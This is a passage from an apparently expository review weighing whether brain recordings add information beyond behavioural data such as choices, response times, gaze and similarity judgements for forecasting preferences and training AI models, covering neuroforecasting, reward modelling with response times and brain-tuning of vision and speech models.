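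Thirty-six projects is a small sample, and 67% accuracy means 24 correct forecasts, where guessing would give 18 on average with a standard deviation of 3. The type of picture used to illustrate a project also predicted its success. Projects illustrated with a face succeeded 83% of the time, those with a place 17%, and those with text 50%. Since the researchers had picked equal numbers of each, someone who predicted success for faces and failure for places, and guessed for text, would have been right about 72% of the time. Nobody could have known this rule beforehand, and the researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the type of picture. Still, predictions from brain scans need to be compared with those a model could make from the item itself, as well as with the opinions of thirty people.

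The researchers repeated the experiment with 32 people and predicted funding outcomes with 55.8% accuracy from behaviour and 61.1% from the selected brain regions. Only 14 of the 36 projects succeeded this time, so always predicting failure would also have been right 61.1% of the time. The researchers describe balancing the two outcomes when they predicted individual choices, but not when they predicted the market. However, their regression analysis, which tests for an association instead of counting correct guesses, linked nucleus accumbens activity to funding in both experiments, so the association is better supported than the accuracy figures.

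Why would a few people's brain activity forecast a market better than the same people's choices? Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, suggest that the value of option o to person i has two parts:

U(i, o) = V(shared, o) + V(personal, i, o)

Averaging over many people removes the personal parts if they vary at random. But if the sample consists of young students and the market doesn't, the personal parts share a bias, and adding more students won't remove it. The researchers propose that the nucleus accumbens reflects the shared part in an early emotional response, before personal considerations enter. Consistent with this, its activity was more similar across people than activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was.

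To test the idea, they reused scans from a crowdfunding experiment and from one in which people watched online videos and could skip the rest of each one. They had 2,956 online workers judge the same crowdfunding projects and 992 judge the same videos. Then they ranked the workers by similarity to the scanned people in age, education and other characteristics, and compared the most similar quarter with the least similar quarter. The table shows how much of the variation in the crowdfunding projects' popularity each source explained.

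| Workers whose choices were forecast | Scanned people's choices | Their brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |

The top row is the closest these studies come to measuring what brain activity adds to choices. Even where the sample was representative, choices explained 19% of the variation and brain activity explained another 16 percentage points. With so few projects, two useless predictors would have added about five points by chance, so the real gain is probably smaller. In the video experiment, choices did not forecast outcomes for either group, while brain activity explained 19% of the variation for the most similar workers and 23% for the least similar.

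In the 2025 study, crowdsourcing thousands of people's choices instead of relying on thirty people's did not solve the problem. The preferences of all 2,956 workers correlated only weakly, at 0.12, with how the projects had fared in the real market, and with 36 projects that is indistinguishable from zero. However, the workers chose which of two films they preferred, at a different time and with a different method from the original market. A question closer to the target, such as a paid forecast of which film would succeed, might have worked better.

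Neuroforecasting also needs little scanning. Genevsky and colleagues found that 20 to 25 people were enough for a statistically significant forecast, and the crowdfunding task takes each person about ten minutes. This amount is enough because the target is a single number for each of a few dozen items, whereas training a large model would require far more scanning.

Other results are mixed. In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* (2026), researchers recorded EEG from viewers watching entrepreneurs pitch for money. Frontal alpha asymmetry, which compares a brain rhythm on the left and right of the forehead, correlated at 0.66 with the amounts raised, while the viewers' own predictions correlated at 0.46. The reported significance levels imply a sample of only about 14 pitches, so the gap could easily be due to chance. In *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal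 cortex in automatic formation of impression*, people's reported impressions of faces predicted whom they later chose at a speed-dating event. Activity in neither the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, nor the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted their choices.

In both the speed-dating study and the first row of the Kickstarter table, the target was the person's own choice, and asking the person worked well. Brain activity had an advantage only when the target was what other people would do. This is narrower than the popular idea that a scanner reveals what somebody secretly wants. It has some relevance to AI because a developer who collects preference comparisons from a small panel that differs from the eventual users faces the same forecasting problem. None of these studies trained an AI system on such forecasts.

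### Missing choices and dishonest answers

Sometimes there is no choice to record. Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, measured brain responses to items in people who were not choosing between them. They used these responses to predict what people would choose when given the choice, including choices about new items and by new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible. It is meant for situations where data on real choices are missing or unreliable, such as when estimating how much people value a public service that nobody can buy. Surveys can also be used to estimate this, but people's hypothetical choices may differ from their real ones.

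Search engines have a smaller version of this problem. If someone reads a page of results and leaves without clicking, the log looks the same whether they found the answer on the page or gave up. A brain signal of satisfaction might distinguish the two cases. A one-line question or a record of whether the person searched again a minute later might also do so, and either would take very little effort to collect.

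Inferring what people value from their behaviour is harder when they have a reason to lie. Suppose a town wants to build a park and charge each resident according to how much they say they value it. Each resident then gains by understating that value. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich, Camerer, Ledyard and Rangel, 2009) reports a laboratory study of this problem. The researchers assigned each participant a value for a shared good, so they knew the true value, and trained a decoder to estimate it from fMRI. The amount each participant paid depended on both their reported value and the decoder's estimate.

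Even a poor decoder can help. Suppose it reads a person's value correctly 60% of the time, and anyone whose report differs from the decoder's reading pays a penalty F. An honest person pays with probability 0.4 and a liar with probability 0.6, so lying costs an extra 0.2F on average. If a lie would save $2, any penalty above $10 makes lying more expensive than honesty on average. The town can give everyone back 0.4F, so that honest people lose nothing on average. It still learns people's values from their reports, and uses the recordings only to give them a reason to report honestly.

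This works only if people cannot mislead the decoder by thinking about something else, and it penalises some honest people by chance. Many motives for lying also have a simpler remedy. For example, a worker who praises a product because their employer might see the answer can fill in an anonymous form instead.

Some economists, such as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, have argued that economists need data on choices but not on brains, because their theories make claims only about what people choose. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes the long history of this view. Early economists thought that people compare the subjective values of goods, but nobody could measure those values except from the choices they were meant to explain. Standard theory avoided this circularity by keeping only the order of people's preferences. The paper argues that this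 leaves the theory unable to explain various biases in human choice, and that neurons whose activity follows the values inferred from choices can provide a separate measure of value.

How strong the economists' objection is for AI depends on what the developer wants to know. Records of choices are the natural data for predicting what users will choose, and a brain recording is worth adding only if it improves those predictions. Choices alone can't show whether users chose badly by their own standards, but using a brain recording to find out requires someone to establish what the signal means.

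### How does anyone know that the decoder is right?

Training a decoder requires examples with known answers. When the target is a hidden state, the answers usually come from people's reports of that state, and this creates the calibration problem. Suppose some raters are bored but politely report interest. A decoder trained on their reports will learn to label that brain activity "interest", and will reproduce the polite answer when a team uses it to find out what raters really think. Researchers also calibrate the neural measure of value on behaviour, in this case choices, but it becomes informative when they apply it to other situations, such as those where the order of two offers has biased the choice.

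One tempting way round the problem is to rely on anatomy. If a brain region was active in earlier studies of deception, a researcher might take activity there as a sign that someone is deceiving. This is called reverse inference, and the psychologist Russell Poldrack warned in 2006 that it is often weak, because the same region can take part in many mental processes. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

P(state | active) = P(active | state) × P(state) / P(active)

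A brain region might be active in 80% of the moments when people are hiding something and in 20% of all other moments. If people hide something 5% of the time, the region would be active 23% of the time, and the probability that someone is hiding something when it is active would be 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%. That is higher than 5%, but more than four out of five accusations based on this activity would be false.

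A forecast avoids this difficulty because researchers can check it without identifying the mental state behind the brain activity. Genevsky and colleagues could compare activity in the nucleus accumbens with Kickstarter funding results whatever that activity reflected. But their explanation, that it reflects positive emotion, relies partly on reverse inference. Their own data are a reason for caution about that explanation, since people's ratings of how positively excited they had felt did not forecast funding. Either the signal reflects something other than the excitement people can report, or people couldn't recall a reaction of a few seconds once they had left the scanner.

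Researchers can avoid the calibration problem by training the decoder on something other than the doubtful reports. They can assign the state themselves, as Krajbich and colleagues did with values, or wait for an outcome, as the crowdfunding studies did. They can also train the decoder in situations where people's answers are reliable, then use it when people can't answer. For instance, researchers could stop people at random moments in a driving simulator and ask whether their attention had wandered. A decoder trained on the answers could then track attention during the rest of the drive, when more questions would disturb the attention being measured.

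Such a decoder can be more accurate than a single report. If people misjudge their attention at random, the errors partly cancel out over many training examples, but errors that everyone shares remain. The decoder also has to work in the new conditions, where people may be more tired or anxious than they were during training, so the researchers should hold back some trusted reports from those conditions to test it.

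### Impossible to elicit, or badly asked for?

Before paying for recordings, a team can ask whether the information it wants is impossible to elicit through behaviour or whether nobody has yet asked for it well. Answering that takes a serious attempt at asking, which may mean letting people express doubt, asking during the task instead of afterwards, paying for accurate answers or removing the reason to lie. Process data, such as gaze and thinking aloud, also count as behaviour to try first. The table applies the question to one example of each kind of target in the 2024 roadmap.

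| Target | A better question to try first | What might remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a doctor's lie was wrong | "How sure are you, and why?" | Reactions that people can't put into words |
| A driver's sense of danger | Pause a video and ask what will happen next | Hazards noticed too briefly to report |
| The steps of a plan | Ask for abandoned steps as well as the final ones | Fast steps that people don't notice taking |
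| A rater's true opinion of a product | Ask anonymously | Motives that people hide from themselves |

The last column contains the possible uses for brain recordings, but the calibration problem applies to all of them. If people could never report a hazard or a motive, and no later event revealed it, researchers would have no correct answers for training a decoder or checking its output. The best candidates are therefore things that people can reveal on some occasions but not when the AI system needs them. A proposal to record brains should specify both kinds of occasion and explain why the signal would mean the same thing in each.

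## How much can richer behavioural data reveal?

If adding brain recordings to a set of labels improves a model, that alone doesn't justify the expense, because the same money could have been spent on better behavioural data. A fair test compares the recordings with the most informative behavioural measure available at the same price. Better behavioural data leaves less uncertainty for recordings to remove.

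Some richer behavioural data takes almost no extra effort to collect. When people answer questions on a computer, the computer also records how long they take. The same is true when they press buttons in a scanner, so researchers who record brain activity during a task often already have response times, and can check whether the brain recordings add any information beyond them.

### Similarity judgements

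Labels record which category an image belongs to, but not what people know about how the categories relate. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that can identify hundreds of makes of car but may miss what a car has in common with an aeroplane.

The odd-one-out task reveals this knowledge because picking one of the three images also marks the other two as the most similar pair. People and models both pick the cake when shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

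The next step is to train vision models on people's choices, but the 4.7 million judgements in THINGS-data cover only 1,854 images. A large model trained directly on them quickly overfits to those images and loses much of what it had learned. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem in three steps.

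First they built a teacher model. They took an existing vision model, which turns each image into a list of numbers x, and left it unchanged. On top of it they learned only a matrix W and a vector b:

x′ = Wx + b

The similarity S(i, j) of two images is the dot product of their new lists. The teacher's probability that a person would treat i and j as the most similar pair among i, j and k is

exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)]

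The researchers chose W and b to fit these probabilities to the human judgements. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, so that the teacher retained what the original model had learned about images.

Next they used the teacher to produce synthetic judgements about ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs. They sorted the photographs into 500 clusters by similarity, repeatedly drew two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded which of the three the teacher chose as the odd one out. They stopped at ten million triplets because adding more brought no improvement. Finally, they retrained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

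The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of the THINGS triplets, against an estimated maximum of about 67%. To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet, which involve distinctions at different levels of abstraction. The table shows how often the models matched the majority's choice.

| Kind of triplet | Models before | Models after | One person against the rest |
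|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Items within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two items from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains came on broad categories. In these categories, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than a single person did, which is possible because individual people often disagree with the majority. The models also improved at ordinary vision tasks. When they learned a category from one labelled photograph, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

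Hebart and colleagues found that three times as many judgements barely improved predictions of new choices, but Muttenthaler and colleagues obtained large gains by using the same collection of judgements differently in training. A team that has stopped benefiting from more crowdsourced data may therefore have a cheaper option than brain scanning. However, Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't train any models on brain recordings for comparison, so their study can't show which source yields more improvement per dollar. The synthetic judgements also contain only the human knowledge that the teacher model learned, along with any mistakes it made. The researchers add that their models don't account for context, and that people from different cultures may judge similarity differently.

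Brain scans of people looking at the same objects probably contain some of the same information as these judgements. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* describes using dimensions learned from the odd-one-out choices in THINGS-data to predict the fMRI responses in the same collection. Where these predictions succeed, the scans are recording information that was already in the choices.

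### Graded labels

A single choice doesn't show how close the decision was, so someone torn between two answers can leave the same record as someone who is certain. A graded label preserves this difference by giving each answer a probability, for example 50%, 45% and 5% for the three possible pairs in a triplet.

Muttenthaler and colleagues estimated such probabilities instead of asking people for them. They used a statistical model that learns how each object resembles the others and how uncertain each resemblance is. Training the teacher on these estimates let it predict people's uncertainty better than an earlier method based on the choices alone, with hardly any loss on ordinary vision tasks. This improvement carried over to the students. For triplets from broadly different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01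 and 0.18 to about 0.5 after retraining, although the training data contained no response times.

A team could also ask people to report the strength of their preferences, using a rating or a slider. This takes more effort, and people may judge that strength badly.

### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when they find one option much better, and slowly when the options are close. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model. While someone compares two options, evidence builds up along a noisy path that drifts towards the better option at a speed u, the difference in how much the person wants the two. The person chooses when the evidence reaches one of two barriers, each at distance a from the start. When u is small, the path wanders, so the decision takes longer and more often ends at the wrong barrier.

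*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this model to combine choices with their timing. The formulas are

chance of choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Setting a to 1 gives these values:

| Strength of preference (u) | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Average decision time (arbitrary units) |
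|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Suppose a system asks someone to choose between two films, using two pairs 20 times each, and the preference has strength 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second. The person has a 70% chance of giving the same answer all 20 times for the first pair and a 99% chance for the second, so the choices will probably look identical even though one preference is twice as strong. The average decision times differ by a factor of almost two, and after 20 answers per pair the gap is about three times its standard error. To estimate the strength, the system can score each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average score by the average decision time. For the first pair this gives 0.96 / 0.48, which is 2.

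Preference strength matters when an AI system has to take risks on someone's behalf. A user may prefer a bold plan to a safe one and the safe one to a disaster. Whether the bold plan is worth a 5% chance of disaster depends on how strong each preference is, not just on their order.

Response times can even correct the preference order inferred from choices. Suppose someone wants tea more than coffee by 1 unit on six days out of ten, and coffee more than tea by 3 units on the other four. They choose tea 60% of the time, but on average they prefer coffee, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. An observer who saw only the choices would wrongly conclude that they prefer tea. An observer who also saw the response times could avoid this mistake, because the person chooses coffee quickly and tea slowly.

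Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, turned this idea into a theorem. Let p be the share of occasions on which a person chooses x over y, with p above one half. Let F(x, t) be the share of the choices of x that they make within time t, and F(y, t) the same for y. If

F(y, t) ≤ p / (1 − p) × F(x, t) for every t

then the person values x at least as much as y on average, whatever pattern the variation in their taste follows. In the example p / (1 − p) is 1.5, and the condition fails because the choices of coffee come before any choice of tea. An observer who applied this test would not conclude that the person prefers tea.

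A second theorem covers choices that nobody has observed. If someone chooses z over x slowly but z over y quickly, then x is probably closer to z in value, so they should prefer x to y. This inference assumes that the variation in taste is symmetric. The theorem measures slowness by a percentile of the response times, and the right percentile depends on how often the person chose z. Comparing average times can give the wrong answer. In the 2021 published version, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that their tools predict choices outside the data with "remarkable" accuracy.

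All of this assumes that stronger preferences produce faster choices. The evidence for that is good, and people are also faster to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are further apart. But it is still an assumption linking behaviour to what people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Timing also can't detect their case of a person who always picks the option they want less, because that person could also choose faster when the difference was large.

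### Response times in AI training

Many of the choices that AI systems learn from are one-sided. Customers of an online shop skip most of the products it recommends, so a skip shows little about how much somebody disliked a product. A quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports simulations built from three datasets of real choices and response times. Within the same total answering time, using both kinds of data identified a person's best option more reliably than using choices alone. Asking mainly about pairs that seemed close, where choices are most informative, did worse, partly because people take longer over close decisions.

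Later work brings the method closer to the reward models that developers use to train language models. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends it to neural networks, with a training loss designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies how a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, without further training. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough for this, and that adding response times solves the problem if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

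Real response times also depend on how fast a person is and how long the question takes to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore ranks response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one worker. It trains the reward model to give the two options a larger difference in reward when the choice was faster, and doesn't need a formula that connects response time with strength of preference. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched a model trained on choices alone while using 61–83% as many comparisons. Shuffling the response times confirmed that the gain came from the information in them.

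For their language-model experiment, however, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference, so their work doesn't establish that the time a rater spends comparing two chatbot answers would help in the same way. A rater may take a minute because the answers are nearly equal, because they are long, or because something interrupted the task. The 2024 study of response times acknowledges that the attention of crdowdsourced workers varies, and suggests eye tracking to filter out unreliable responses. The evidence so far is a good reason to record response times, which takes very little effort, but it is too early to count on a saving of 17–39% in real training.

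Response times may also help with errors that people share, which extra raters can't average out. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) proposes a way to use response times in surveys to estimate how much systematic bias has distorted the answers. If the method works for ratings of AI systems, it would weaken one of the best arguments for brain recordings.

### Gaze and clicks

Eye tracking shows which parts of a picture or text a person looked at, for how long and in what order, so it is a natural way to find out what a rater noticed before choosing. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added gaze features to reward models for language models. For each word, these included the length of the first look, the total reading time and the number of looks. The paper reports that adding them improved the reward models' accuracy at predicting people's preferences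 by more than 10%.

Because real gaze data are costly to collect, the researchers did not track the raters' eyes but produced these features with two existing models that predict how people would read a given text. The predicted gaze depends only on the text, which the reward model already has, so it contains nothing about how a particular rater read a particular answer. It can still help because the gaze-prediction models learned from earlier readers and can pass on that knowledge in a form that is easy to use. The experiment is evidence that knowledge about reading improves reward models, but it does not test whether tracking the raters themselves would improve them further.

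Researchers could do the same with brain recordings. An encoding model fitted to recordings of people reading can predict brain activity for any new text with almost no extra effort. A fair test would then compare predicted brain activity with predicted gaze.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also claim that eye tracking "does not suffer from human biases", which is too strong. Gaze may be harder to control than a rating, but a bold heading can attract a reader's eyes without affecting what they think of the answer. People can also look at a word while thinking about something else.

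Click maps are a cheaper way to locate what matters in an image. A person clicks on the parts they consider most important for recognising the object, or uncovers a blurred picture piece by piece until they can name it. The clicks might fall on the faces of the fox and cat and the arms of the starfish, and a developer could then train a model to rely on those regions instead of the background. Clicking on important parts records what people believe they use, while uncovering a picture tests what is enough for them to recognise it, so the second method is more likely to capture a reaction that people can't explain.

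### Thinking aloud

Gaze and clicks don't show what a person did with the information they took in. Psychologists have long studied this by asking people to describe their thoughts while they solve a problem. Mineault and colleagues recommend collecting such descriptions on a large scale, together with eye and mouse tracking, as training data for AI. These descriptions are ordinary text, which language models can learn from directly.

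Mineault and colleagues say that descriptions of this kind have already proved useful for training AI. They support this with the same work on mathematics that they cite for process supervision. That work is good evidence that a model benefits from learning intermediate steps, but weaker evidence for thinking aloud as a measurement of thought, because a mathematical step can be correct and useful even if nobody thought of it in that form.

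Introspective reports are most likely to mislead when they come after the event or concern the cause of a choice. A chess player who explains a move after winning knows that it worked, and may describe a plan that took shape only later. Someone asked why they preferred one chatbot answer will usually give a sensible reason, whether or not it affected their choice. In the crowdfunding experiments, people's ratings of their own excitement did not forecast which films would get funded, but their brain activity did, modestly. Describing thoughts as they occur avoids hindsight, but talking slows people down and may change how they approach the task. A developer can check reports against other process data. For example, eye tracking can show that a rater who says they compared the sources in two answers never looked at them.

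### Centaur

Researchers can also collect ordinary choices from a much wider range of tasks, instead of recording each answer in more detail. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model on about ten million choices that people had made in psychology experiments. The model learned to predict each participant's next choice from a text version of the experiment. After this training, the model's internal activity also predicted brain recordings better than before, although the model had never been trained on brain data.

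This result weakens the case for buying brain recordings to make a model more brain-like, since large amounts of cheap behavioural data achieved some of the same effect. It doesn't make the recordings redundant, because a model can get better at predicting brain activity and still leave most of it unexplained. Any information the recordings add would be in that unexplained part.

Critics have objected to the larger claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. The paper also argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, even data that had nothing to do with human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers who judge systems only by their outputs may rate a system that thinks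 and one that doesn't as equivalent, so matching human choices can't establish that Centaur thinks like a human.

Neither objection matters much to a developer who only wants to predict people's choices, but both matter a great deal for recovering hidden processes, because different processes can produce identical behaviour. Centaur's match with brain recordings is a partial answer, because it tests the model on something other than choices. But brain recordings can also fail to distinguish between models, since two language models trained for quite different tasks have predicted listeners' brain activity equally well.

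Mineault and colleagues suggest using large behavioural datasets to fit an explicit model of how people carry out a task. Researchers would infer the model's hidden variables from people's behaviour and use them to train an AI system. For example, the psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of possible steps. A model of this kind could estimate which branches a person considered before acting. The method needs no new kind of data, but it fails if the researchers' candidate models don't include the way people actually think.

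### What remains hidden

These methods reveal a good deal of mental content that might seem private. Odd-one-out choices reveal how people organise concepts they have never tried to define. Response times can reveal how strongly someone holds a preference, and either choices or response times can indicate how unsure the person was. A brain recording meant to supply one of these quantities needs to outperform the corresponding behavioural measure.

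Gaze data might even help show whether Alice, the poker player, wants Bob's money or is attracted to him. If she spends ten seconds studying his face instead of her cards, attraction becomes somewhat more likely, though good poker players watch faces too. An eye tracker costs far less than a brain scanner and provides some of the same evidence about how she reached her decision.

Behaviour is much less informative about motives that people hide from others or from themselves. A rater who praises a product to please an employer can do so quickly, while looking at all the relevant parts of the page, and can still mislead when asked to think aloud. Mental steps too fast to put into words also stay hidden, unless they affect eye movements.

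The last gap in behavioural data occurs when people are not doing anything measurable. Someone listening to a story makes no choices and has no reason to look anywhere specific, and stopping them to ask questions would disrupt the listening. A scanner can record their brain response throughout. Researchers could ask other listeners about each passage afterwards, but they would have to use those answers to estimate responses at thousands of moments they hadn't asked about.

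## Does training on brain recordings improve AI models?

Speech models, which work directly on sound, are natural candidates for training on brain recordings of people listening to stories. These models recognise speech sounds well but represent the meaning of words poorly, and large parts of a listener's brain respond to meaning. If learning to predict brain activity teaches a speech model something about meaning, the model should do better at tasks that involve no brain recordings.

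### Brain-tuning step by step

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tested this idea on three existing models: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes incoming sound. They used public fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom had listened to 27 podcast stories lasting 6.4 hours in total. The procedure has six steps:

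1. Match the sound to the scans. The researchers ran the model on 16 seconds of audio at a time, moving forward a tenth of a second after each run, and then reduced its output to the scanner's rate of one image every two seconds. To allow for the slow blood response, they let each moment of sound affect the scans over ten seconds.
2. Discard the noisiest voxels. They kept only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person.
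3. Add a prediction layer to the model. This layer averages the model's output and uses it to predict the activity of every remaining voxel.
4. Calculate the brain loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded activity.
5. Adjust the new layer and most of the original model to reduce this loss. The researchers used 24 stories for this, two more to decide when to stop, and the last to test the brain predictions.
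6. Put the recordings aside and test the model on speech tasks. For most tasks, they trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activity and scored it on new audio.

Moussa and colleagues used the brain loss without a task loss because the models had already completed their ordinary training. For each listener, they brain-tuned a separate copy of each model on that listener's recordings.

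They tested the models on six tasks: transcribing speech, detecting which phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) a clip contains, identifying a spoken word, working out the intent of a spoken command, telling three types of sentence apart, and recognising emotion. The brain-tuned models beat the originals on every task except emotion. Two of the three models also became 30% better at predicting new brain recordings in regions that respond to meaning. The recordings added less than 0.7% to the audio used in the original training.

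### Three controls

A gain over the original model doesn't establish that the recordings taught it anything about the task. Brain-tuning also gives a model extra stimuli, extra training and a second goal. The second goal alone can help, because a model that has to satisfy two demands has less freedom to memorise accidents in its training data. Anything that limits memorisation in this way is called a regulariser, and adding random noise during training is a common example. A claim of added information therefore needs three controls:

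- Shuffled recordings, in which the researchers pair each stimulus with the brain response to a different one. If these help as much as the real pairs, the gain didn't come from what the recordings contain about each stimulus.
- A generic regulariser, such as artificial noise or blurred images, which costs almost nothing.
- Behavioural data that cost as much as the recordings did.

Outperforming shuffled recordings is often too easy a test. Moussa and colleagues found that training on shuffled recordings generally made their speech models worse than the original models, presumably because learning to predict the wrong brain response is harmful. Models trained on the real recordings comfortably outperformed those trained on shuffled ones. The match between sounds and brain recordings therefore mattered, but cheaper data might have matched the sounds just as well.

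Only the third control tests whether brain recordings add information beyond behavioural data. A model could pass the first two using information that a few hours of labelling would also have supplied.

### Vision: robustness from mice and monkeys

The best-known early results came from animals. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues showed photographs to mice while recording thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. The responses were noisy, so the researchers trained a model to predict them, then used its predictions to estimate how similarly the mouse brain would respond to the pictures in millions of pairs. They trained an image classifier with an added penalty for representing the pictures in a pair as more or less similar than the mouse brain would. The classifier did about as well as a conventionally trained one on clean pictures and much better on noisy ones. It was also harder to fool with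 adversarial attacks, tiny changes to a picture chosen to make a model misclassify it.

In 2023 Joel Dapello and colleagues used electrodes in six macaques to record from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the brain's processing of objects. Models trained to match these recordings resisted adversarial attacks better and made errors more like people's. The benefits carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. A developer who wanted this robustness across thousands of categories might therefore need recordings that cover them all.

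Two other studies suggest cheaper ways to get some of these benefits. In 2020, Callie Federer and colleagues trained image classifiers to match recordings from monkey visual cortex, and the classifiers became modestly better at recognising objects. Training on random data with the same statistical properties as the recordings also improved performance, so at least part of the gain came from those properties and didn't depend on the data describing what a monkey saw. A comparison with plain random noise wouldn't have shown this, because plain noise lacks those properties.

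In the second study, published in 2023, Zhe Li and another group of colleagues investigated why brain-like models are robust. Any picture combines low spatial frequencies, which are broad patches of light and dark, with high ones, which carry edges and fine texture. The researchers made hybrid pictures from the low frequencies of one photograph and the high frequencies of another, and checked which of the two a model recognised. Models trained to resemble the mouse brain relied more on low frequencies than ordinary models did, and so did other robust models that had not been trained on brain recordings. Adversarial attacks often work through fine detail, so a model that ignores it is harder to attack. Simply blurring the pictures beforehand also protected models against attacks and other kinds of image damage.

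Mice see fine detail poorly, so it makes sense that a model trained to resemble a mouse would also make little use of it. The recordings may still have been worth making, because they led researchers to this useful property. But once researchers know about it, a developer can get much of it with a blur filter, without buying more recordings.

### Vision at a larger scale

Each of those experiments used one kind of recording. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, brain-tuned vision models on six public datasets, which include fMRI, EEG and MEG from people and electrode recordings from macaques. Training alternated between batches of recordings and batches of labelled ImageNet photographs, so the models had to reduce both a brain loss and a labelling loss. The researchers fitted and froze the linear mapping from the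 model to the brain before this training, so training could reduce the brain loss only by changing the vision model.

For a small vision transformer, average neural predictivity rose from 0.529 to 0.535 as a fraction of the noise ceiling, while its accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. In relative terms, it predicted the brain about 1% better and made about 6% more mistakes. Four other models also became better at predicting the brain and less accurate at naming objects. The small transformer's accuracy fell with each of the six datasets.

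The gain in predictivity is small but seems real. It passed a control with shuffled recordings, and a model trained on one dataset usually became better at predicting the others, even those recorded with a different method. In most datasets, the gain also kept growing as the researchers added recordings. So the recordings contain something general about vision that the models hadn't learned from labelled photographs, but learning it didn't help them name objects.

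This is surprising because, among models trained without recordings, those that name objects more accurately also predict the brain better. Good training on photographs probably improves both, and training a model directly to raise its brain score doesn't provide more of that training. The accuracy figures don't show whether brain-tuning has other benefits. A model could lose a point or two on ordinary photographs and still gain the kind of robustness that Li and Dapello reported.

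Two of the six datasets, one fMRI and one MEG, come from THINGS-data, which also supplied the odd-one-out judgements in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study. Researchers have therefore trained vision models on both brain recordings and human judgements of pictures from the same collection, and only the judgements clearly helped with ordinary tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Muttenthaler and colleagues first used a teacher model to generate more judgements, whereas Gokce and colleagues trained on the recordings directly. The two groups also used different models and tests. Using the same teacher-and-student procedure on the recordings would allow a much better comparison.

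The results also depended on the model and brain region. The small transformer usually gained more in predictivity than two convolutional networks, an older design that builds in more assumptions about images. Recordings from later stages of visual processing produced larger gains than recordings from early ones. A team that tested only one network and one brain region could easily have concluded that brain-tuning has no effect.

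### What speech models learned from listeners

Moussa and colleagues went further than most in looking for alternatives to the brain. They kept the story audio the same and changed what the model had to predict:

| What the speech model learned to predict | Result on the speech tasks |
|---|---|
| The matching fMRI | Better than the original on all but emotion |
| Shuffled fMRI | Generally worse than the original |
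| Hidden parts of the audio, as in its first training | About the same as the original |
| The internal activity of a larger speech model | Equal to the original or better, but usually below brain-tuning |
| The internal activity of a language model given the text | Better than the original on two tasks |

The last row is the most important for deciding whether to pay for scans. The researchers gave the stories as text to two language models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, and trained Wav2vec 2.0 to predict those models' internal activity. This helped it detect phonemes and tell sentence types apart, the two tasks on which brain-tuning had helped most. On both tasks, training on Llama 2's activity worked slightly better than training on brain recordings.

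A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its internal activity is a product of behavioural data. Moussa and colleagues treat the result as support for their main claim, because it suggests that brain-tuning and language models both add meaning. They may well be right, but if both add the same meaning, it can come from text, which costs far less than scans for a collection of recorded stories. However, brain-tuning also brought some improvement on the other tasks, where the language models didn't give a comparable gain.

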